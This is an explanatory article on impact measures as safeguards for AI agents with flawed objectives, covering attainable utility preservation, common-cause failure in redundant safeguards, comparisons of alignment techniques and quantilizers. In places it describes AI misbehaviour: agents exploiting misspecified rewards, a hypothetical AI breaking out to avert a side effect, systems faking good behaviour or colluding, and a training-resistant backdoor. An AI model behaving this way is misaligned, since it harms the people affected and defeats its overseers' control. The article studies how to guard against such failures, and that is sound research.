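# Impact measures as a safeguard for powerful AI agents with imperfect objectives

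## What is an impact measure, and what is it meant to guard against?

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an AI agent's action or plan changes the world, or what anyone can still achieve in it. AI safety researchers have worked on such rules since about 2012, hoping to keep a capable system from doing great damage if its designers gave it the wrong goal. In the usual proposal, the agent still pursues its goal but loses points for the changes it causes along the way. Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

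### A robot, an errand and a vase

Suppose a robot's only task is to fetch a parcel from the far side of a room, and a vase stands between the robot and the parcel. In reinforcement learning, the robot is an *agent*, and the *state* of the world here includes the positions of the robot and the parcel and the condition of the vase. At each moment the agent picks an *action*, such as stepping forward, stepping to the side or standing still. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number assigned by the designers' reward function to what just happened. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, that is a little below 1.

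The *Q-value* of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can from then on. An agent that knows its Q-values can act optimally by picking the action with the highest one.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for picking up the parcel and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. If it walks straight through the vase, it reaches the parcel on its fifth step, so the reward is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, at the start. Going around takes seven steps, so the reward is worth only 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Stepping forward therefore has the higher Q-value, and the robot breaks the vase even though it is working correctly. It may track the vase as part of the state, but no reward depends on whether the vase is intact. A more patient robot, with γ = 0.99, gains only about 0.02 from the shortcut but still takes it.

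Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made this example standard in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using a robot that moves a box across a room. They argued that a reward function covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the others no weight. An agent that maximizes it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at the task.

The designers could fix this case by adding a penalty for breaking the vase to the reward function. With a penalty of 1 point on the third step, the shortcut's value falls to about 0.66 − 0.81 = −0.15, and the robot goes around. But the room also holds electrical sockets, furniture, walls and people, and the designers would have to think of every one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, rejects this approach as laborious, brittle and unlikely to scale. *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital, an online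 reference work on AI alignment, adds that a blacklist of forbidden effects goes out of date when the system becomes able to affect something new.

Lists work where people can write them. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained with a penalty on destructive actions took about a sixth as many of them as agents trained on the outcome alone, and issued more productive commands overall. However, each rule has to name a concrete action that a program can check, and people can't write such a rule for damage they didn't foresee. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests how language-model agents handle unlisted harm by giving them a task whose instructions never mention possible harm to animals. The agents have to use fuel to avoid that harm.

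### Why omissions cost more as agents grow more capable

A weak agent can cause few losses larger than a broken vase. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered three goals that look harmless: making paperclips, filtering the spam in an email account, and curing one person's cancer. A system of modest ability would probably pursue them roughly as intended, for instance by improving a production line or sorting messages. A very powerful system could instead make more paperclips by taking control of the Earth's resources, end the spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy the cancer cells by killing the patient.

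The goals are the same in both cases, but the powerful system has more plans to choose from. Extra plans can raise the best score available on the stated goal but never lower it, and nothing in the score protects the parts of the world that the goal leaves out. The fetching robot would take down a wall if it had the means and doing so saved it a step. Armstrong and Levinstein concluded that designers who try to write safety into the goal itself have to add more clauses as the system becomes more powerful, starting with "don't kill anyone" and going on to cover imprisonment, happiness and perceived liberty.

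Amodei and colleagues argued that unplanned changes will do harm on average, even if some are improvements, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. Some changes also cannot be undone. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The designers can correct the function the same afternoon, but that won't repair the equipment.

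### Value learning, safeguards and impact penalties

An agent's *objective* is the goal or reward function that its designers built or trained it to pursue. It is imperfect when it differs from what the designers want. The most direct remedy is a better objective. *Value learning* means inferring what people want from their behaviour, choices or feedback, so that an AI system can pursue it. A robot that had learned human preferences well would walk around the vase because people don't want their vases broken. The *main method* is whatever the designers rely on to give the agent the right objective, and it is usually value learning.

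A *safeguard* is a second protection, meant to prevent catastrophe when the main method fails. Unlike the main method, it does not have to make the agent behave well, so an agent with a bad objective and a working safeguard might still waste money, annoy people or break a vase.

Impact measures are candidates for this role. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, summed up the aim as the "do nothing else" part of a task. The standard way to turn a measure into a limit is an *impact penalty*: multiply the measured impact by a weight and subtract the result from the objective. Armstrong and Levinstein wrote this as

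U = u − μR,

where u is the agent's ordinary objective, R is the measured impact, μ is the weight and U is the score the agent actually maximizes. For the robot with γ = 0.9, the shortcut is worth about 0.12 more than the detour, so any discounted penalty above 0.12 on the shortcut, beyond what the detour itself incurs, makes the robot go around. The measure does not have to mention vases. It could, for instance, register that the robot has made it impossible to return the room to an earlier condition.

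Subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward is less simple than prohibiting irreversible change outright, but it lets the agent make irreversible changes that a task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an agent that can cross a room without breaking a vase but cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A flat prohibition would stop it from making the omelette however much its users wanted one. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving a few steps by breaking the vase, but not the large reward for making the omelette.

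This flexibility is also a weakness, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a large impact. An *impact cap* instead sets a fixed upper bound that the agent may not exceed, whatever the gain. Amodei and colleagues suggested something similar, giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact. Penalties and caps both need a *baseline*, the state or course of events with which the agent's effects are compared. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), work on side effects often uses what would happen if the agent took no action.

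### From reduced impact to attainable utility

Stuart Armstrong, later Levinstein's co-author, set out an early version in 2012 in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He observed that the most important fact about an unrestrained superintelligent AI is its goal. If it is going to fill the universe with paperclips, it hardly matters who wins the next election. By contrast, he said an AI has reduced impact if the world would not look very different without it. He thought reduced impact would give people time to correct errors, improve their security, and perhaps move from a flawed first design to a good one, though he did not expect it to solve the whole problem.

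The first objections came in the comments, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a huge penalty on changes to the world would lead a system to exert a great deal of power to keep the world on its reference course. In his example, a question-answering AI gives an answer that makes someone sneeze. The sneeze happens to prevent a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida, so the AI breaks out and destroys Florida itself. Another commenter replied that the agent can always do nothing, which scores better than drastic intervention if the goal is worth at most 1 point and the intervention reliably incurs a penalty of more than 1.

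Armstrong's follow-up of 2013, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, relies on the same arithmetic. (The title alludes to "domesticity", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the idea.) The AI in this post earns 1 point if at least one paperclip gets made, and it can take one of three courses:

| Course of action | Score on the goal | Impact penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Build a paperclip or two | close to 1 | close to 0 |
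| Reorganize the universe to make sure of the paperclip | very slightly closer to 1 | very high, if the measure works |

Subtracting the last column from the middle one gives the modest plan the best score. Later proposals mostly keep this structure but differ in how they compute the penalty.

Amodei and colleagues brought the subject into mainstream machine learning in 2016. They listed negative side effects among five practical research problems and used ordinary robots as examples because they thought discussing superintelligence invited imprecise speculation. Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, dated 2015 and posted in 2017, still focused on the older problem of very powerful systems and offered several candidate definitions of impact. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues, at DeepMind, separated the choice of baseline from how to measure departures from it. They also introduced *relative reachability*,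 which measures how much harder it has become to reach other states, compared with the baseline.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Alex Turner argued that the trouble came from looking for "effects on the world", and proposed measuring changes in what an agent is able to achieve. Making one paperclip leaves nearly every other project possible, while converting the planet into paperclips makes most of them impossible. His method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a set of *auxiliary goals*, which are extra reward functions that need not be human goals. He said success would mean unaligned agents, of any intelligence, that do "small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things".

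*Conservative Agency* followed in 2019 with tests in small grid worlds, where randomly drawn auxiliary goals were enough to make agents avoid several kinds of side effect. Turner's essay sequence *Reframing Impact*, published in 2019 and 2020, set out the wider theory. Work in this line continues with *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP and replaces its fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts as the agent operates.

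### What Turner claimed in 2019

In the opening essay of *Reframing Impact*, Turner wrote that an impact measure would be the first proposed safeguard that "maybe actually stops a powerful agent with an imperfect objective" from "ruining things", and that it would do this "without assuming anything about the objective". He hedged the claim with "maybe", and he was describing what a good impact measure would offer, not saying that anyone had one. The phrase "ruining things" also limits the claim to catastrophe.

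The claim has two parts, and an impact measure could satisfy either alone. The first is that the safeguard requires no assumptions about the agent's objective. The measure gives a broken vase the same number whether the robot is fetching parcels, making paperclips or pursuing something nobody intended, so the designers do not have to predict how the objective will go wrong.

This is easier to accept for the measure than for the penalty built on it. Armstrong and Levinstein required u to have an upper bound, with scores near the bound fairly easy to reach, because otherwise a big enough gain would outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact. This is a mild assumption about the objective, and designers can impose it without knowing which objective is correct. Choosing the penalty's weight raises a similar difficulty. A penalty of 0.2 on the shortcut protects the vase when the parcel is worth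 1 point, but fails when it is worth 100. A cap on impact avoids this problem, as long as the agent stays within it.

The other part is that the safeguard does not need to know what people value. Turner's reason was that a safeguard is pointless if it fails whenever value learning does. A measure is *value-agnostic* if its definition uses no information about human values. A hand-written list of vases, sockets and animals is not value-agnostic, even though it would work alongside any objective, because it consists entirely of information about human values. *Conservative Agency* puts the idea in technical terms: an agent that keeps its options open for arbitrary goals will often keep them open for the correct goal too, "even without knowing anything about it".

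People disagree about whether a usable impact measure can be value-agnostic, meaning that it doesn't draw on human values. Arbital's entry considers an AI that cures cancer. People will notice that they are well, hospitals will lose income and the population will rise, and nobody would want the AI to prevent any of this. If the cure kept replicating until it consumed the biosphere, that would also be a consequence of finishing the task. The entry leaves open whether a value-agnostic rule could allow the earlier consequences but forbid this one.

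## Why must a safeguard not fail whenever the main method fails?

Turner's reason in *Reframing Impact* for keeping human values out of an impact measure, that a safeguard is pointless if it fails whenever value learning does, was one he had already given in 2018 as advice to people who design such measures. He told them to avoid "shared points of failure". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

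1. Designers add a safeguard for the cases in which the main method fails.
2. A safeguard that fails in those same cases adds no protection.
3. So designers should choose a safeguard that does not share the main method's causes of failure.
4. The main method is usually value learning, which may fail because it needs assumptions that are hard to get right.
5. So a safeguard for that case should not depend on value learning.

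Step 1 is close to a definition. Step 2 is strictly true only if the overlap is complete, because a safeguard that shares only some of the main method's weaknesses can still help with the rest. Turner allowed for partial overlap in 2018, writing that an impact measure could draw a little on a roughly correct picture of human preferences, but would then be wrong at least to the extent that the picture was wrong. How much a given overlap weakens the safeguard is a matter of probability.

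### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if the main method and the safeguard both fail in the same case. Then

P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(safeguard fails | main fails),

where the vertical bar means "given that". This holds whatever the relation between the two protections. If they are independent, the last term is simply the safeguard's overall failure rate. If they share causes of failure, it is higher.

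Take a main method that fails 10% of the time and three possible safeguards:

| Safeguard | Overall failure rate | Failure rate when the main method has failed | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10% |
| Reliable and independent | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Reliable but dependent | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Unreliable but independent | 30% | 30% | 3% |

The independent safeguard protects much better than the dependent one, although it fails three times as often. In 100 cases, the dependent safeguard fails ten times, and eight of those failures occur in the ten cases where the main method also fails. It fails only twice in the other 90 cases. Testers who watched it while the main method was working would therefore record a failure rate of about 2%, against 30% for the independent safeguard, and would probably choose the wrong one.

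Independence is not the best possible result either, because the safeguard's failure rate matters only when the main method fails. A safeguard that failed half the time, but only when the main method was working, would reduce the joint failure rate to zero.

The more safeguards there are, the more it matters whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

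### What engineers have found about backups

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several backups. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), a report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces these failures to two ingredients. One is a root cause that can disable a part. The other is a coupling factor, such as a shared design, supplier or maintenance procedure, through which the same cause reaches other parts. For two redundant parts, the commission's model gives

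P(both fail) = (α₁Q)² + α₂Q.

Here Q is the probability that a given part fails, α₁ is the share of failure events in which one part fails alone, and α₂ is the share in which a common cause makes both fail.

Suppose Q is 1% and α₂ is 5%. If the parts failed independently, the joint failure rate would be 0.01%, but the formula gives about 0.06%, roughly six times as much. If the manufacturer then makes each part ten times as reliable, the formula gives about 0.005%, roughly fifty times the figure for independence. The term for separate failures shrinks with the square of Q, while the common-cause term shrinks only in proportion to Q. Past a certain point, better parts reduce the risk much less than the designers expect, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from common-cause failures.

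Couplings are also easy to miss. In one of the NRC's cases, an emergency diesel generator failed to start in a monthly test because paint had jammed rods in its fuel system. The NRC did not consider this an isolated fault, even though nobody had recently painted the other generator. The plant had not properly done the checks its procedures required after maintenance, and the same lapse could have disabled the other generator in some other way. For the same reason, the NRC does not treat a successful test of the other generator as proof that the two were independent.

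Outside nuclear power, the best-known model of layered protection is psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which Reason (2000) presented to medical readers. Each barrier is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through when the holes line up. A single event can open holes in every slice, so it is optimistic to assume that they open and close at random, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* and most other descriptions do. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of three checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient: a label on the X-ray, a mark the surgeon makes when meeting the patient, and a last look at the records in the operating room. In the example, an emergency defeats all three because the technologist mislabels the X-ray, the patient is unconscious when the surgeon arrives, and nobody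 has time to check the records.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

These cases show that shared failures happen, but not how much a deliberate effort at independence can prevent them. Software offered a cleaner test through N-version programming, in which several people separately write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all at once and takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

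Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a trusted reference program.

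Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced fewer than 130 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

Using programmers from two different universities did not help much. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, and about half of all the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and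 Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

Two programs written by people who never meet can still tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard and 90% are easy, and each program fails on 55% of the hard inputs and 5% of the easy ones. Each then fails on 10% of all inputs. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both programs fail on 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 3.3%, of inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 1%.

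Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines. They concluded that N-version programming may work less well than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

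The finding has since held up for programs written by AI coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the entry test, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

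Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the method, and they point out that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But that figure overstates the benefit of voting, because 27 of the programs never failed on their own, and any trio with at least two of them never fails either. Such trios account for 10,296 of the 11,844. The worst cases are more informative. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419. Voting removed failures peculiar to one program but not failures that programs shared.

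Giving two methods different origins seems to make their failures somewhat more independent, but not much more. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI systems build, defend and test, cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable.

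All of these experiments compare programs that do the same job. An impact measure does a different job from value learning, so there is no particular reason for both to fail in the same cases, which supports Turner's position. Still, the experiments make it rash to assume that two protections fail independently because different people wrote them or because they look different on paper. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for systems that must almost never fail. The same would apply to a safeguard against catastrophe. Nobody can let the main method cause enough disasters to measure how often the safeguard works, so the case for independence has to come from the design.

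Knight and Leveson drew a similar lesson from hardware, where designers deliberately build in diversity by looking for ways one cause could disable several parts and changing the design to prevent this. Turner's advice to leave learned values out of the impact measure follows the same approach.

### When a second protection makes things worse

A backup safeguard can do harm as well as fail to help, as the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about plans to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sagan described three ways extra protection can backfire.

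An added component can cause failures of its own. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Adding engines makes it less likely that all will fail, but more likely that one will catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, an added guard could be an insider who works for the attackers. For an impact penalty, the comparable risk might be Yudkowsky's worry that a heavy penalty could itself drive a system to drastic action. The formula for joint failure omits such cases, so a full account has to add the disasters that the safeguard causes when the main method would have worked.

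People also shirk when they know that others are checking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason.

Finally, people take more risks when they feel protected. In Norman's example, the operators of a machine with a second limit detector will run it past the first limit because they trust the backup. An AI developer might likewise release an agent with a less carefully tested objective because an impact penalty is in place. With the independent safeguard that fails 30% of the time, the main method's failure rate could rise from 10% to 33% before the developer was worse off than with no safeguard. With the dependent safeguard that fails in 80% of the bad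 cases, it could rise only to 12.5%, so even slight complacency could cancel the little protection that safeguard gives.

The evidence on whether redundancy backfires is mixed. When Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force, adding guards first raised security and then lowered it because of infiltrators, and shirking made the decline worse. Risk-taking alone did not cause a decline, but it left the system exposed to infiltration. Other risk analysts have said that Sagan overstates the dangers of redundancy. In *When failure is an option*, a study of aviation regulation, Downer (2009) argues more narrowly that regulators' reasoning about redundancy leads to imperfect predictions of its effects in practice. An extra layer can therefore do more harm than good, most likely when it shares many failures with the other layers, but this is not a case against safeguards in general.

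### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai applied this reasoning to AI alignment by asking which techniques would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements those judgements with an AI system's, which follow written principles.
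- Weak-to-strong generalization lets a weaker supervisor train a more capable model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and a stronger system learns from the combined result.
- Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a neural network that go with concepts such as honesty.
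- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

Against these they set seven conditions that could defeat a technique. Their judgements come out like this:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will or can pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
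| Systems start early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
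| Systems carry over the wrong lessons from alignment training to new situations | All except Scientist AI | – |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization add little overhead and fit current practice, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Every condition that may defeat RLHF may also defeat RLAIF, so on this analysis adding RLAIF as a backup covers none of RLHF's weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share few weaknesses with these techniques, but they greatly reduce performance or require a lot of human labour. Debate and representation engineering have intermediate overhead and complement each other well, since only the last condition in the table defeats both.

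Dung and Mai conclude, in line with the example of the 30% safeguard, that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses. They call their analysis exploratory and uncertain, and say that neither list is complete. Their entries are judgements, not measurements. They count a technique as vulnerable if it has a non-negligible chance of failing under the condition, so two vulnerable techniques may still fail on different occasions. The text and the table are also inconsistent in places. For example, Dung and Mai write that systems trained by iterated amplification may deceive or collude, but their table marks the technique as safe from both.

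Impact measures are not among the seven techniques Dung and Mai examine, so their paper gives no direct evidence on whether an impact penalty would fail when value learning does. The answer depends on what the two methods have in common.

### What a safeguard can share with the main method

A safeguard and the main method may share information about human values, a training process, a model of the world, and the people and pressures behind deployment. A value-agnostic definition of impact removes only the dependence on human values.

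The dependence Turner had in mind is shared information about values. Suppose a company asks people to rate plans, trains the agent's objective on the ratings, and uses the same ratings to decide which changes count as impact. If the raters overlook a kind of pollution that takes ten years to show, neither the objective nor the impact measure will account for it. New raters might not help, because they could easily miss the same slow harm, much as students in Virginia and California made the same mistakes in geometry. A measure that counts the states of the world the agent can no longer reach does not use the ratings, so gaps in them cannot affect it.

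The objective and the impact limit can fail together even when their definitions have nothing in common. If the agent learns both in a single training run, whatever makes it learn the wrong objective may also make it learn the wrong limit.

A less obvious shared point of failure is the agent's model of the world, which it uses to predict both how well a plan serves the objective and how much impact the plan will have. Suppose the fetching robot mistakes a glass vase for a rubber one. It expects to knock the vase over without breaking it, so the predicted impact is close to zero and the penalty does not stop it. An objective that penalized breaking vases would not have stopped it either. A value-agnostic impact measure does not protect against this error, because the error is in the predicted outcome that the measure scores, not in the learned values.

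Finally, the same people usually choose the objective, set the weight of the penalty and decide when to release the system. A company afraid of falling behind may cut short its tests of the objective and also lower the weight, because a cautious agent gets less done. Dung and Mai treat the sacrifices that safety requires as a separate failure condition, and the NRC looks for shared causes of failure in a plant's procedures and management as well as in its machines. The calculation for hard and easy inputs also applies to rushed and unrushed projects, even if the measure contains no information about human values. If a tenth of projects are rushed, and each protection fails in 55% of the rushed projects and 5% of the others, both fail together in about 3.3% of all projects, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

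## Why not use value learning, mild optimization or corrigibility as the safeguard?

In a technical appendix to *Reframing Impact*, Turner considered three other safeguards: value learning, a form of mild optimization called quantilization, and corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction. He wanted a safeguard that still works when value learning has failed and doesn't depend on first solving some other "opaque, hard problem". He doubted each of the three on at least one of these grounds, though their defenders have answers to some of his doubts.

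### Value learning as its own backup

Designers might try to use a second value learner, trained on different data, as a safeguard for the first. Turner objected that value learning is impossible without assumptions, and that good enough assumptions could be very hard to get. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a theorem that supports the first claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

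Armstrong and Mindermann study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's reward function from the person's behaviour. This is difficult because behaviour depends both on what the person wants and on how well the person pursues it. They therefore describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a *planner* that turns a reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the person's skill and bias. As a best case for the system, they assume it already knows the person's policy perfectly, so watching for longer cannot help.

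Take someone who chooses tea over coffee every morning. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes tea | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, dislikes tea | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards are |

The same construction works for any policy. If the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, the person counts as perfectly rational. Reversing the signs of both the rewards and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Every possible reward function fits the observed behaviour, because some planner ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour.

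Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, since applying p to R gives π. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for π with a few extra lines, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself.
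2. A few extra lines also turn a program for π into any of the three explanations in the table. For the person with no preferences, the program wraps π in a planner that ignores rewards, then adds a reward function that is zero everywhere.
3. These three explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Whatever pair (p, R) correctly describes the person, the pair (−p, −R) fits equally well and is about equally simple, because getting from one to the other only takes two changes of sign.

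The last step is the most alarming, because a system that settled on −R would work against everything the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept as sensible is more complex than the three in the table. It has to describe human biases in detail, including that an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so a sensible explanation contains choices that the behaviour does not settle. Even a small difference in complexity would matter, because the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit of program. Twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely.

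The theorem shows that machines need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions to learn values. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The theorem does not rule out value learning, and people make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree. Assuming that the tea drinker usually picks what they like rules out the last two rows of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let a system infer the rest.

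Evidence about how a person thinks might also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing, and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two motives have opposite reward functions but lead to the same action. Someone who could read her reasoning could tell them apart, provided they knew what each part of it stood for.

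Value learning is a problematic safeguard because easy assumptions about how people's choices reflect their values fail in hard cases. For example, two value learners that both assume people mostly choose what they want will probably conclude that a smoker who keeps trying to quit wants to smoke, even if they learned from different smokers. A backup with different assumptions would do better, but its designers would have to know which assumptions are likely to be wrong.

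Leading laboratories already rely on assumptions like these. Dung and Mai describe the standard training sequence of the mid-2020s, in which a language model learns first from a large body of text, then from examples of good answers, and then from feedback. RLHF assumes that raters can recognize a good answer, and that the reward model, which learns from their judgements and scores answers in their place, represents their preferences faithfully. RLAIF assumes that the judging model applies its written principles correctly. RLAIF has worked even when the judge and the model in training started as the same model, but any flaw in that model can then carry over to both. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment in which human feedback, training on good examples and training on deliberately difficult inputs all failed to remove a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that made the model misbehave.

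### Quantilizers

Turner called quantilizers the most plausible alternative to impact measures. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them as a way to pursue a goal without pushing it to extremes. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash.

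A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a list of possible actions with a probability for each, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it comes close to picking the best-scoring action on the list, as an ordinary maximizer would.

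Suppose people trying to make money on the stock market are equally likely to choose any of a million plans, one of which would cause a crash. If that plan is the most profitable, a maximizer will choose it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 10,000 most profitable plans, so its chance of causing the crash is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the human rate.

The general bound follows in two lines. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Keeping only the top fraction q can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most 1/q, so

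Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that the objective leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

The bound holds even if nobody knows what c is, so it covers crashes, pollution and harms that no one has thought of. This makes quantilizers a serious candidate for an independent safeguard. They also avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because taking a base distribution from people requires predicting what they do, not explaining why they do it.

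Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee scores higher on the objective. Adding a bonus for human-like behaviour to the objective doesn't give the same protection. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post defending the method, points out that an agent that maximizes this combined objective tends to settle on one fixed action, which could do unlimited hidden harm.

Tests have given quantilizers some support. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared them with imitators and reinforcement learning agents on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed objective. One task rewarded a car for being far to the right, when it was supposed to reach a finish line. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when it was supposed to stay up and move forward. In the third, a pinball player could score by trapping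 the ball between two bumpers. The reinforcement learning agents exploited all three flaws, and the quantilizers did better than they did on what the designer wanted. But the quantilizers clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

One of the guarantee's two known gaps is that it assumes the features the objective leaves out are mostly harmful. If some human actions also do great good that the objective leaves out, that good can offset the harm in the average, and a quantilizer may select the harmful actions and lose the good ones. According to *When to use quantilization*, this is the realistic case for a fully general, autonomous agent, and only imitation keeps a guarantee in that case.

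MIRI also acknowledged that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the stock market example suggests why. If the agent makes 10,000 separate decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash is about 63%. If people made the same decisions, it would be about 1%.

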